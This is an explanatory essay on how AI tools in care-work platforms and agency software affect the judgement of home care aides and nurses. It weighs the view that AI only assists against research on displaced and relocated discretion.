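# How AI in Worker Platforms Changes the Judgement of Frontline Care Workers

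## Care workers, discretion and the platforms they work through

Frontline care workers are paid to give or arrange care in direct contact with the people who receive it. They include home care aides, nursing assistants, nurses, support workers and social workers. Home care alone employs about 3.2 million people in the United States, according to the National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), a three-part series on AI and the home care workforce. Many care workers now find, receive, carry out or record their work through a worker platform, which may be a gig marketplace, a staffing app or the software of the agency that employs them.

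Some of these platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to match workers with clients, flag risks, recommend changes in care or draft notes. The companies behind them usually say the AI helps a person who still makes the decisions. How far that is true depends on what the worker was deciding before the software arrived. Following an aide through a visit is the easiest way to see this.

### A morning visit

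This example is an invented two-hour visit to a woman in her nineties who has dementia and lives alone. Care workers have faced each of the choices it involves, either while a researcher watched or by their own account in interviews.

A home care aide starts work by checking her list for the day. *Putting patients first* (Hertzberg, Magelssen and Heggestad, 2024) describes lists from three Norwegian municipalities, where Hertzberg accompanied home care staff on their rounds. The lists allowed two minutes for giving medication and ten for a shower. At some agencies, a scheduling system now picks the clients on the list. The aide logs her arrival at each client's home on her phone. If the payer is Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the state must log the time, place and type of care through software called electronic visit verification (EVV).

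When a client refuses a wash, the aide can coax her, skip it, or leave it for a colleague. *How does the delivery of paid home care compare* (Brown, Leverton and colleagues, 2022) checked the care plans of 17 British clients with dementia against 100 hours of observed visits. One plan covered this case, with instructions to try again in the afternoon and to offer a choice of two outfits even if the client declined the wash. Others amounted to little more than "personal care, food, meds and drinks", and a few were nearly two years old. Aides may also get instructions from relatives that conflict with the client's wishes. In *Supporting independence at home for people living with dementia*, an ethnography of homecare, a family carer tells the aide to ignore the client's wish to stay in bed and put her in her chair. Aides in that study often felt unsure whether they could challenge such an instruction.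 Software can influence these decisions through the care plan. CarePredict sells a wearable device that tracks eating, walking speed and bathroom trips, and its system recommends changes to the plan.

Changing dressings is a nurse's job, but a home care aide may find a soiled one on a pressure sore when no nurse is there. A home care worker quoted in *‘We're the Eyes and Ears… out There’* said that you can't leave a dirty dressing on, and that the district nurses might take a few hours to come. The aide can call and wait, or call and change it herself. Sensors and wearables can now send some warning signs directly to clinicians. One product, Sensi.AI, analyses sound in the home for early signs of agitation and sends the worker a phone prompt with advice on how to respond.

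Care workers sometimes stay with a client after the scheduled time is up. "You can't just walk away when someone is crying", a Norwegian nurse told Hertzberg. In *We just get paid for 12 hours a day*, several American aides said that they often stayed past their paid hours because a frail client needed them. An electronic visit verification (EVV) system will log the late departure, but it will log the reason only if it has a field for it and the aide fills it in.

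Care workers also use discretion in what they record. Two of the Norwegian staff left extra care out of the record because they feared a reprimand from their manager. In Brown and colleagues' study, an aide logged an observation on her phone while the client ate lunch, and the researcher in the room felt that this disturbed the visit. Dictation tools are meant to remove that burden. The second report in the National Council on Aging series describes Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which turns a conversation between clinician and patient into clinical notes, and suggests that developers could adapt these tools for home care. They would also change the choice about what to write, because an aide who now leaves out ten minutes of comforting a client would have to delete them from a draft.

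Few aides have all of this software at once. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says AI tools in long-term care are mostly in pilot stages. The National Council on Aging found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the products it catalogued.

### Discretion

Each choice in the visit is an exercise of discretion, a worker's freedom to choose between courses of action by her own judgement, within rules that others set. The standard account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, social workers, health workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Lipsky argued that such workers have considerable discretion over "the nature, amount, and quality of benefits and sanctions" that their agencies provide, and that their many small decisions together become the policy that citizens experience in practice.

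Lipsky argued that agencies don't simply replace discretion with better rules because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and because society wants a response to the particular person as well as an impartial one. He added that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Discretion is a matter of degree, since legislators and managers fix the main categories and levels of benefit, and some jobs that involve the public leave little to decide. Adding rules may not reduce discretion, because staff with a long and contradictory rulebook have to choose which parts to apply.

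Lipsky's cases show how workers regain discretion that a rule has taken away. Veterans Administration hospitals in the United States could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors appear to have listed patients as awaiting admission when they thought those patients needed treatment but not a bed. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the waiting category at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme.

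Staff can also use the same ingenuity to treat people unfairly. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its projects by race with a rule that staff could offer an applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff stretched the exceptions, coached favoured applicants and processed everyone else by routine, so the elderly white tenants they had always favoured kept their advantage. This case supports the argument for taking discretion away from care workers, and anyone who wants to protect that discretion from software needs to address it.

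Lipsky wrote about public employees, and his theory applies only partly to platform workers. *Bakkebyråkratiets yttergrense* applies the theory to Norwegian home care staff who look after older people with mental health problems, and calls them "extreme street level bureaucrats". Lipsky's reasons why the work needs judgement hold in any client's home, whoever pays the aide. His account of workers' power applies less well, because it relies on trade unions, collective bargaining and civil service rules, and a nurse who books single shifts as an independent contractor usually has none of these.

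Discretion in care work covers three different matters, and software can affect one and leave the others alone.

Discretion over care covers decisions about the client, such as whether to press her to wash, how long to sit with her and when to call the nurse. Discretion over the terms of work covers which clients a worker takes, at what hours and for what pay. Discretion over the record covers what the worker writes down, how she words it and what she leaves out.

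Hertzberg and colleagues' three municipalities show that discretion over care, workload and the record can vary separately. In two of them, managers left the work with patients to the staff, who treated the official care decision as a guide, offered showers on days that weren't "shower day", and swapped patients mid-shift when a visit ran long. These staff had wide discretion over care and some over their own workload. In the third, managers insisted on the official decision and reprimanded staff who departed from it. Staff there gave extra care anyway and protected it by leaving it out of the record. If they had lost their discretion over the record, they would probably have lost some of their discretion over care too.

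But leaving care out of the record has drawbacks. A patient coordinator in the strict municipality explained that city hall allocates resources from statistics, so unlogged care can't justify more staff. Brown and colleagues saw clients lose out too. One aide found that if she lowered the bottle after a first refusal, a woman who usually took two sips would open her mouth and drink much more. Nobody added this to the care plan, and colleagues had no way to learn it.

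### Three kinds of platform

On a **marketplace** platform, clients or families search for and choose a worker themselves. *Care & the Platform Economy in the UK* (Deutsch, 2025), a mapping exercise for Oxfam, defines these platforms by the ranked and sorted pool of candidates they show prospective employers. Hireup, an Australian example, connects people with disabilities and older people with support workers. Its *AI Transparency Statement* lists three uses of AI: matching on availability, skills and compatibility; flagging unusual activity and possible risks for a person to review; and helping with communication.

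An **on-demand staffing app** fills individual shifts. According to Clipboard's *Fast answers to Frequent Questions*, American hospitals, nursing homes and assisted living facilities post open shifts, and licensed professionals, all independent contractors, browse and book them instantly. Clipboard calls itself a marketplace, but facilities don't choose from worker profiles before each booking the way Hireup clients do. The worker takes the shift, so it matters to her how early she sees it.

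An **agency or employer platform** serves workers who already have an employer. Honor, a large American home care network, uses AI to schedule its aides with clients by availability, skills and preferences. The company reports better retention and more satisfied clients, but has not published independently verified results. The software takes over part of a coordinator's job, and the aide sees only the resulting schedule.

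Deutsch points out that marketplace and on-demand care platforms influence hiring through sorting and ranking, whereas a ride-hailing app's algorithm dispatches a worker automatically. Sorting and ranking can deepen racial and other biases among the people who hire.

Much of what platforms do involves no AI in any demanding sense. The National Council on Aging separates automation, which carries out a fixed process, from systems that learn from data and adjust over time. Sorted that way, the functions described so far look like this:

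| Function | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Matching workers with clients | Hireup, Honor | AI, by the companies' own description |
| Flagging unusual activity | Hireup | AI flag, then human review |
| Detecting agitation from sound | Sensi.AI | Machine learning |
| Drafting notes from speech | Dragon Copilot | Speech recognition and a language model |
| Early access to shifts | Clipboard | Plain rule on attendance |
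| Logging the time and place of a visit | EVV | Plain record |

A platform's simple rules can matter more to a worker than its learned models. Clipboard gives each account a score based on its attendance history, and workers with higher scores see new shifts before others do. According to The Markup's *What Happens When Nurses Are Hired Like Ubers* (2023), the app deducts 85 of 100 points when a nurse misses a shift, and she may need weeks or months of steady attendance to earn them back. ShiftMed, a competitor, publishes similar thresholds in its *Attendance Policy*. A worker whose "show rate" is below 70% can claim no more than three shifts at a time, and none more than 72 hours ahead. At 30% or lower she goes on probation, during which a cancellation brings a 14-day suspension. A nurse can at least work out in advance how such rules will affect her, which she generally can't do with a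 learned ranking because the weight on each factor is learned from data and may change.

### Algorithmic management

Researchers call the use of software to do a manager's tasks algorithmic management. Noponen, Feshchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?*, trace the term to a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues, who defined it as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the institutional arrangements that support them. The definition turns on the task and ignores the technique, so Clipboard's points count as much as Honor's scheduling model. The review cites a list of six functions, to which care work supplies ready examples:

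- monitoring, as when the Clipboard Health app tracks a nurse's location in the background as her shift approaches;
- goal setting, such as the minutes allotted to each task;
- performance management, through attendance scores and show rates;
- scheduling;
- compensation, such as the rate attached to a shift;
- job termination, which on a platform means deactivation: the worker loses her access and with it her work there.

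Noponen and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and concluded that companies have so far used these systems mostly to control workers and have neglected the systems' capacity to help them. They also describe the literature as fairly critical, with little disagreement. Deutsch notes that public and academic debate about platform work has centred on food delivery and ride-hailing. The review's conclusion is therefore a less reliable guide to care work.

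### Why care is a hard case

A time and a location cover most of what a delivery company needs to know about a delivery, but much of the value of a care visit lies in the relationship, and technology can take over that part of the work. Hamblin (2022), in *Technology in care systems*, reviewed studies of robots in care homes and found that they encroached on the valued side of the job, while staff kept the routine tasks and gained new ones. In Japan, care workers who had enjoyed leading an exercise class had to copy the movements of a robot called Pepper that now led it, and watch the robot in case it fell over.

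The National Council on Aging puts the median annual wage of American home health and personal care aides at $34,900 and reports that 36% of home care workers live in or near poverty. Workers on such low pay can't easily afford to be suspended, or to spend two weeks seeing only the shifts that others haven't taken.

Women do most of the care work. All 16 aides whom Brown and colleagues observed were women, and Deutsch reports that migrant, Black and minority ethnic women are over-represented among in-home platform care workers. Deutsch links their low pay and thin protection to an old habit of treating care as unskilled. That habit also affects software design, because a company that believes the job consists of washing, feeding and giving medication will see a list of timed tasks as a complete description of it.

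Finally, care workers usually work alone in private homes, where managers can't see them. The record is often a manager's only source of information, so a tool that monitors speech, tracks location or drafts notes changes the relation between aide and manager far more than it would on a hospital ward, where colleagues can see each other work. Some aides might welcome that for their safety. The Norwegian staff visited clients who kept weapons, and a nurse there was afraid of one patient who had stood holding a knife. Working unobserved let her colleagues give an extra shower on the wrong day, but it also meant that staff faced such patients alone.

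## The view that AI assists and people decide

The companies base their claim that their AI only helps on the assistive principle, under which AI may inform or suggest, but a person makes the decision and is responsible for it. Companies often shorten this to "AI is assistive only", or promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. Regulators and many care workers hold the same view.

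### What its holders promise

Hireup, the Australian marketplace for support workers, describes its AI as designed "to support choice, not to make choices for people". The AI may recommend workers, but the company says it doesn't decide whom a client can work with or block a client from a worker she has chosen. A Hireup employee confirms every significant outcome, including deactivation and account suspension. Hireup also keeps a register of approved uses, labels its AI features, holds a named person accountable for each system, and takes complaints about harmful or biased results through a feedback form.

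Under these promises, the people who decide are mostly clients and Hireup's own staff, and the support worker is someone whose account they review. A company can keep all of these promises without letting the worker decide anything.

Bottomley's *AI Usage Policy* for edyn.care, a British home care company, requires carers to use human judgement at all times, check whatever AI produces, and never base a care decision on it alone. They may use approved tools to draft messages, proofread and find training material. They may not use AI for diagnosis or for safeguarding decisions, which concern suspected abuse or neglect, and they need explicit approval before they upload a care plan, a care note or a medication record. The policy keeps AI assistive largely by keeping it away from care. Without access to the care plan, a tool can give little help with decisions such as whether to press a client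 to wash.

Wales allows AI a much more direct role in clients' care. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025) describes tools that suggest care plans, find trends in a person's records and rank requests for support by urgency, with a warning about each. Lisa Trigg, a director at Social Care Wales, writes in the foreword, "The human connection, your experience, and your judgment should always take precedence." The guide also gives workers a "right to ask questions", under which they should challenge and correct output that looks wrong or unfair.

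England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), takes the same view. The first principle for care providers in its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, is that "AI can enhance, but not replace human decision making". Stephen Kinnock, the UK care minister, had earlier said at the conference described in the University of Oxford's *AI in Social Care Summit* that he wanted AI that "enhances, rather than replaces, human care".

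In the United States, the National Council on Aging makes the fullest case for this view in a three-part series. The federal Administration for Community Living paid for the series and hosts it, but does not necessarily endorse its contents. On its own web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency calls for tools that strengthen the human relationships in care and don't replace them. Espinoza, who wrote the second report, and Howell summarise the series in *Generations*. The experts they consulted, some of them support workers, overwhelmingly rejected the idea that AI could or should replace human judgement.

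Care workers have also stated the principle themselves. Frontline workers from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford in May 2024 and set out what they wanted in the Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024). They said that they often worked a full day without a break, and that others ignored their professional opinions despite their experience of the people they support. They were confident that AI could assist them but could not replace them. Workers who accept an invitation to discuss AI may not be typical, but their statement is evidence that the principle is not only a company slogan.

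### The argument step by step

These statements share an argument, which the American reports come closest to spelling out:

1. Software takes over paperwork and searching.
2. Advice from software adds to the information a worker has.
3. The worker keeps the decision.
4. So her judgement improves, or she has more time to use it.

The best figures on paperwork in these statements come from a public employer. Social workers at Torfaen County Borough Council in Wales tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and, according to Social Care Wales, estimated that it saved them 50 to 80% of their time writing case notes and 33 to 44% of their time on reports. One of them wanted to be supporting families, "not sat at my desk". Home care aides write far less than social workers, so they probably have less time to save.

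Besides saving time, AI help with drafting can give some aides more discretion over the record. Oxford researchers who interviewed care workers for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025) heard that workers whose first language isn't English were especially likely to use tools such as ChatGPT for care plans and notes. With this help, such a worker can write down what she saw in the detail she wants.

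The time AI saves benefits the client only if the employer keeps it in the visit. An agency could instead use it to fit in another client. The National Council on Aging's *New Research Outlines the Promises and Risks of AI Use* (2026) reports the view of Howell, who works there, that AI can give workers more time for people "when implemented well".

The National Council on Aging proposes dividing tasks beyond paperwork between AI and people. A smart pill dispenser can release each dose on time, remind the client and prevent a double dose. The aide can find out why the client doesn't want the tablet, which might be because of the cost, a side effect or a lid the client can't open. A scheduling system can weigh skills, travel and availability, leaving the coordinator free to work out why an aide and a client who match on paper don't get on.

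The case for AI advice starts from the many decisions care workers make without enough information. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care* (2024) describes them as working with uncertain diagnoses and treatments, clients' preferences and costs, and suggests decision support could help. Less experienced staff may benefit most. Scott Code, a technology specialist at LeadingAge, an American association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says research shows the biggest gains often go to lower-performing staff, provided employers give them access and training.

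Decision theory supports this step when the information is free and the person knows how reliable it is and can ignore it. Under those conditions, they can't expect to choose worse with the information than without it. In an invented example, a sensor looks for early signs of infection. An infection is present on 50 of every 1,000 mornings, and the sensor raises an alert on 40 of them. It also raises a false alert on 95 of the other 950, so about three in ten alerts (40 out of 135) signal a real infection. An aide who knows this will take the client's temperature and ask how she slept before calling the nurse, but one who doesn't may treat each alert as an emergency, or stop looking at alerts after a week of false alarms.

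Evidence that AI advice helps residents does not by itself show that it improves staff's judgement. The National Council on Aging cites a peer-reviewed study of CarePredict, the wearable that recommends changes to care plans. The study covered 490 residents of six assisted living communities over 24 months and found a 40% lower hospitalisation rate and a 69% lower fall rate where staff used the device. Staff could have produced these differences by judging better or simply by responding to more alerts.

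This view depends most on the claim that the worker still makes the decisions. If she doesn't, faster paperwork and better advice could leave her with less to judge. People who hold the view recognise this risk. The National Council on Aging calls AI in health monitoring "an additional information source, not the final authority", and in the same report warns that relying too heavily on AI for scheduling may weaken the judgement of clinicians and workers. It also quotes Sayard Evans, who runs a disability support organisation in Arkansas and keeps reminding colleagues, "This is just a calculator—and you have to check the math".

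### Choosing when and where to work

Workers who like gig platforms tend to say they want to choose when and where they work, a reason that has little to do with advice or paperwork. The National Council on Aging lists caring duties at home and trouble with transport among the pressures on home care workers, and the workers who met in Oxford complained of very little work-life balance. A nurse who books single shifts through an app can pick one that fits school hours and the bus, whereas an aide on an agency rota has to ask a coordinator.

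Choosing shifts is a real gain for workers, and a defender of platforms can fairly say that traditional employers often give them less choice. But it gives them discretion only over the terms of work. A nurse may choose her own shifts and then spend them following prompts, while an aide with no say over her rota may have wide freedom at the bedside. Choice of shifts is therefore not evidence that software leaves a worker's judgement about clients intact. The value of that choice also depends on which shifts the app shows her and what they pay.

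### Five conditions

No statement on a website can establish that the worker keeps the decision. That depends on how the software, the length of the visit and the disciplinary rules work together. The holders' promises and the care workers' own demands can be turned into five conditions that a researcher, an inspector or a union could check:

1. The worker knows that AI is at work.
2. She has the time and information to judge its output.
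3. She can depart from it.
4. Nobody penalises her for the departure itself.
5. She answers only for what she controls.

A schedule or a ranked list of clients doesn't show whether a company used AI to produce it. Hireup promises to label its use of AI. The workers who met in Oxford asked for basic AI awareness for every employee whose company uses AI, and wanted this included in the Care Certificate, the standard induction training for care staff. An inspector could ask aides which of their tools use AI and compare the answers with the employer's register.

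Checking an AI tool's output takes minutes that many aides don't have. Social Care Wales advises workers to put the same question to a tool in different ways, ask a colleague for a second opinion, and avoid tools that can't explain their sources. This advice suits a social worker in an office, but a Norwegian aide who is alone with a client and has two minutes to give medication can't follow it. The CQC warns that human oversight of AI can add to workload and that staff may lack the training to check what a tool produces. Training may also be slow to arrive. The Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* (2026) notes that most care providers are small and lack the back-office staff of larger organisations, and that many care staff probably feel they lack the digital skills to use AI well.

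Whether a worker can depart from a recommendation depends partly on the design of the screen. She can if a dictation tool lets her rewrite its draft, but not if an app won't close a visit until she has ticked every recommended task, regardless of the company's policy on human judgement. Experiments would need to test separately whether workers use this freedom and whether clients do better when they do.

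An aide may be able to dismiss an alert but have a manager who asks about it every time she does. That is why the condition on penalties is separate from the one on freedom to depart. It covers only penalties "for the departure itself", because an employer may properly discipline a worker who ignores a warning through carelessness. The fair comparison is between two workers who took equal care and whose clients fared equally well, but only one of whom followed the system. If the other loses shifts, rating or standing, she is being penalised for disagreeing. Neither Hireup nor edyn.care promises that this won't happen. Hireup's human review of deactivations comes closest, but a reviewer could uphold a penalty based only on disagreement. In *Whose Data Is It Anyway?*, Gerlich, who runs the Care Workers' Charity, reports growing concern that employers may use AI tools to monitor performance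 and standardise practice.

Companies, regulators and care workers differ most over responsibility. Bottomley tells edyn.care's carers that safeguarding responsibilities remain with them. Social Care Wales tells staff not to blame AI for mistakes, because they are responsible for their own work. The workers who met in Oxford wanted employers to take full responsibility for any harm from AI when staff had followed procedures. Gerlich warns that, without clear answers, AI may shift liability onto care workers "while stripping them of agency".

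The two positions are closer than they look. An aide who has time to read a drafted note but signs it with a wrong dose has made a mistake. If her agency set a fall sensor to ignore slow slides from a chair, however, she is not at fault for relying on it as instructed when it gives no alert. What she can fairly be held responsible for therefore depends on whether the other four conditions hold, and a policy that makes her responsible should first give her time to check and freedom to disagree.

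### The objection from care values

Some people who want AI to assist care workers think that keeping a person in charge of each decision is too modest a goal. The Oxford project on AI in adult social care began in February 2024 and grew to include more than 70 organisations and individuals, among them care workers, people who draw on care, care providers and technology suppliers. Its founding statement (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024) said that AI's main purpose should be to improve care and help people who draw on it live more autonomously, while supporting those who provide it.

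The project's subsequent white paper defines AI use in care as responsible when it "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care", which include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. Participants reached the definition by asking what care offers people before they asked what AI could do, and they deliberately didn't start from problems such as staff shortages. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care*, defend this approach, arguing that policy which starts from perceived problems tends to overlook the wider ethical setting and can compromise the quality of care.

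The project supports human oversight, and its white paper doesn't criticise the phrase "human in the loop". But its reasoning reveals a gap in the five conditions. Suppose an agency is short of staff and buys software to identify visits it could shorten. A coordinator knows that the software uses AI, has time to study each suggestion, may refuse any of them without penalty and answers only for her own choices. All five conditions hold. Yet she only ever decides which visits to shorten, nobody asks whether shortening visits is a good use of the tool, and over a year many clients lose the ten minutes in which someone sat and talked to them.

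A defender of the assistive principle has two replies. The first is that someone has to decide how values apply in each case. The project's six values can conflict, as when a night-time sensor protects a client's wellbeing but takes away some of her control over her own bedroom, and the word "unfairly" in the definition implies that some breaches are fair. The aide who knows the client is often the best person to settle such cases. For example, software might suggest dropping a lunchtime visit because the client has been eating well, when the aide knows that she eats only in company. The aide can act on that knowledge only if the five conditions hold.

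The other reply is that companies can easily adopt the language of values. Hireup already speaks of choice and control, and Bottomley reminds carers that clients' wellbeing comes first. Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, calls this danger "care-washing": products that appear to support dignity and autonomy but serve the company. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether an aide lost shifts after rejecting a recommendation than whether a product respects dignity.

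These replies show that the five conditions are necessary for care values, but not that they are sufficient. The aide can save one client's lunchtime visit, but she can't change the target the software is set to meet for all the agency's clients. A suggestion repeated across hundreds of visits will shape the service even if workers often reject it. The Oxford project therefore wants care workers and people who draw on care to help design the tools, and the workers who met there added that developers should pay them for it.

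## The views that judgement moves to the system or to other people

When an agency buys software to find visits it could shorten, someone has chosen that goal, and the choice affects more clients than any single aide can. Critics of the assistive principle disagree about where judgement then goes. Some argue that it is displaced, passing from the worker to the system and so to the people who design it. Others argue that it is relocated, so that a coordinator, a call handler, a client or the worker herself still exercises it, but elsewhere or in another form.

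### From the official to the designer

The best-known study of displacement, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), is about student grants rather than care. It traced how a Dutch government department awarded the grants over several decades. At first, officials knew most of the applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

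The department began using computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the step before, because a computer can print a standard decision only if someone has already sorted the cases into categories. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. They still had formal authority, the right to decide, but had lost real authority, effective control over the decision. After a 1986 law fixed the assessment in detail, clerks just typed in the forms, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves.

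Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Street-level officials handle whole cases and use computers to keep records. Screen-level officials work through software that leads the assessment, and are only partly involved in each case. In a system-level bureaucracy nobody handles routine cases, and the staff build, link and maintain the software.

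Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under a system introduced in 1990, a camera records the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

Neither change abolished discretion, which designers and legal staff now exercise when they decide what a vague legal term will mean in the software. An administrative court rejected their translation of the travel-expense rules for student grants into software. An error in the software affects every student the rule covers, whereas an official who misread the rule would have wronged only her own applicants.

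Moving judgement away from frontline staff can still be an improvement. Software does not look out of the window to see who came by car, and it would have made it harder for Boston's housing staff to favour the tenants they preferred. Partial automation may be worse than either full automation or none. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that most errors arose where an expert system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. That finding raises a difficulty for the assistive principle, because an official who accepts or rejects a computer's proposal is a human in the loop.

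Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large offices that process routine cases under a legal framework, and explicitly excluded teachers and health workers. They expect automation to go furthest where the law has an if/then structure, the organisation is large and centralised, and many staff do similar tasks. A duty to help a client live as independently as she can has no if/then structure. Assigning aides to thousands of visits, allotting the minutes and calculating pay, as a large home care agency must, come much closer to having one. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect software to take over decisions about schedules and pay well before it takes over decisions about care.

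Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens updated the argument in *Automated Discretion* (2020). In 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions, and they decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The researchers still made no claims about social work or the police, but they noted that police forces use algorithms to choose where to send officers, who then do ordinary street-level work. They concluded that information technology "draws off" some discretion and structures what remains. An aide whom an app sends to an address is in much the same position as those officers.

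### Failure loops in low-status work

The Dutch software mostly did its job. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, explain how software could displace workers' judgement even when it does the job badly. They reviewed American research on social work, home health care and school teaching, and drew on their own fieldwork with all three groups. An AI failure loop starts, in their account, when managers and developers expect too much of AI and too little of workers. They describe six kinds of failure, each of which makes the others more likely:

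- Expertise misunderstanding: developers start from a mistaken idea of what the workers know and do.
- Managerial over worker needs: the tool serves the organisation's targets at the workers' expense.
- Design exclusion: workers have no part in the design, or count for less than the others who do.
- Inappropriate evaluation: the tests favour the AI and miss what the workers do well.
- Forced use: workers have no power to refuse the tool.
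- Unwarranted blame: workers take the blame for its shortcomings.

If a tool fails and managers blame the staff, the failure looks like proof that the staff lack skill, and the next developer has even less reason to consult them.

Home health aides provide many of the same services as nurses, but other professionals rarely see them do it. Kawakami and colleagues quote a nurse who told the researcher Osterman that aides notice when something changes "but are not taken seriously". Insurance executives, agency heads and policymakers told Osterman that aides were wonderful people but belittled their skills.

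Developers have mostly built technology for people other than home health aides. A 2022 literature survey found only nine studies of technology that could support aides. In seven of them aides were one of several groups of possible users, and none followed the long-term effects on aides. Investors and governments put their money into care robots, products for patients and software for managing aides. A review of 27 papers on care robots found mixed results at best and little time saved, because staff had to operate and maintain the robots. Aides who spoke to researchers worried that AI matching them with patients would overlook personality, compassion and empathy. Some expected to lose what little contact they had with their agency.

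Hospitals and academics spent decades and millions of dollars on decision tools that doctors ignored, and developers then began to ask doctors what they needed. Kawakami and colleagues argue that aides can't influence developers this way because they can't refuse to use the tools. But they also report that when some teachers abandoned AI tutoring systems that didn't suit their classrooms, school districts and developers often blamed the teachers. Refusing a tool probably improves the next one only if developers respect the people who refuse it.

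The home health case is better evidence that aides have no say in design than that software makes their decisions in the home, since so few tools reach them there. The review's child welfare example is better evidence about decisions. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen reports of child maltreatment see a risk score from 1 to 20. Developers trained the tool to predict whether the authorities would take a child from home within two years, but the law and their own training require the staff to judge immediate danger. The staff had to use the tool and feared for their jobs if they disagreed with it too often. They still disagreed with it, but kept to a "budget" of disagreements. Judges who receive similar scores in criminal cases can ignore them without risking their jobs.

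### Discretion that changes hands

Other researchers doubt that technology has any single effect on discretion. Buffat's (2015) review, *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, distinguishes the curtailment thesis, that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion, from the enablement thesis, that it gives frontline workers new means of acting. The same device can do both. For example, last week's notes on a phone can show an aide that a client has stopped finishing her drinks, and can also show a manager that the aide skipped the wash. Buffat argues that the result depends on the setting and on how the organisation introduces the technology. A recent comparison across sectors, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, likewise traces much of the variation to how each sector made decisions before automation.

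In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen (2018) reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. Digital discretion is their term for the use of computerised routines and analyses to influence or replace human judgement. They suggest that it can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. In home care, a rule that gives the same minutes to two clients with the same assessed needs would treat them equally, but would leave an aide less room to respond when she can tell that one of them is grieving.

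Busch and Henriksen only partly support the view that judgement moves to the system or to other people, because they also concluded that the scope of street-level work is shrinking. Their review is also dated. *ICT and discretion*, which covers studies from January 2017 to October 2022, found that AI had become by far the most common technology in this research, which it was not in Busch and Henriksen's review.

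Busch later interviewed Norwegian judges, tax caseworkers and policymakers for a doctoral thesis, *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy* (2019). The judges and caseworkers considered discretion necessary where information is uncertain, the decision is serious or the law is complex. An aide who finds a client drowsy at noon has uncertain information and a serious decision to make. Busch also distinguished three degrees of automation. In an "infocracy" digital tools inform the worker, in a "canocracy" the computer decides but a worker may overrule it, and in a "robocracy" no person takes part. One home care agency could use all three at once, with a fall sensor that alerts the aide, a scheduler that a coordinator may overrule, and a payroll program that docks pay for late arrivals without human review.

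Zouridis and colleagues report that Jorna and Wagenaar, who studied two Dutch organisations, found that staff in system-level bureaucracies still used discretion to interpret and choose, but the technology concealed it. The Veterans Administration doctors who listed patients as awaiting admission show how this can happen, since whoever enters the data can influence the result.

De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) studied 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation lowered the discretion the inspectors thought they had. This perception did not explain the effect of automation on how they enforced the rules. With more automation, they became both more legalistic and more accommodating, and the researchers saw no evidence of curtailment. Inspectors differ from aides in many ways, but the result is a reason not to treat a worker's sense of lost freedom as proof that she behaves differently.

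In telecare, judgement moves to people whom the client may never meet. A typical British system connects a pendant alarm to a call centre, where a handler decides whether to send a response team, ring a relative or call an ambulance. Hamblin draws on a study of 60 older people in England, in which the devices very rarely failed but users often said that theirs hadn't "worked", because the response was poor or not what they had expected. Call centre staff have devised workarounds for faults in these systems, and some of these have led to permanent changes. Some users pressed the button because they wanted to talk. A handler who stays on the line exercises discretion over care, although many handlers follow strict protocols while a computer times their calls.

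### Power beyond the software

*The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (van Doorn, 2024) argues that on gig platforms, the software that manages workers is only part of the company's power. A platform's hold on a worker depends heavily on how much she needs its money, which depends on her family, health insurance, benefits and other prospects. The paper is based on 151 interviews with food couriers and domestic cleaners in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York.

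Cleaners are the closer comparison with home care workers because they also work alone in other people's homes. Tish, a cleaner in New York, at first found the cleaning app Handy liberating. It paid her $15 an hour, more than she had ever earned before, and for a while $22. Handy tied the higher rates to customers' ratings and a monthly number of jobs, and it later introduced fees for lateness and cancellation. When her grandmother fell ill and Tish cancelled several jobs at short notice, Handy charged her between $10 and $40 for each. Eventually the company permanently shut her out, and she lost access to the record of almost 700 jobs that she could have shown to a new employer.

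Pablo, a courier in Berlin, at first had a small employment contract with Deliveroo, health insurance through his wife, and state benefits. After he went freelance, he had to buy his own insurance, and he later lost the benefits as his earnings rose. He then worked as many hours as he could and accepted nearly every order, partly because he believed that Deliveroo sent fewer offers to riders who refused them, which the company denied. Van Doorn describes these two lives in depth but doesn't present them as typical. They show how dependence can build up, but not how often this happens.

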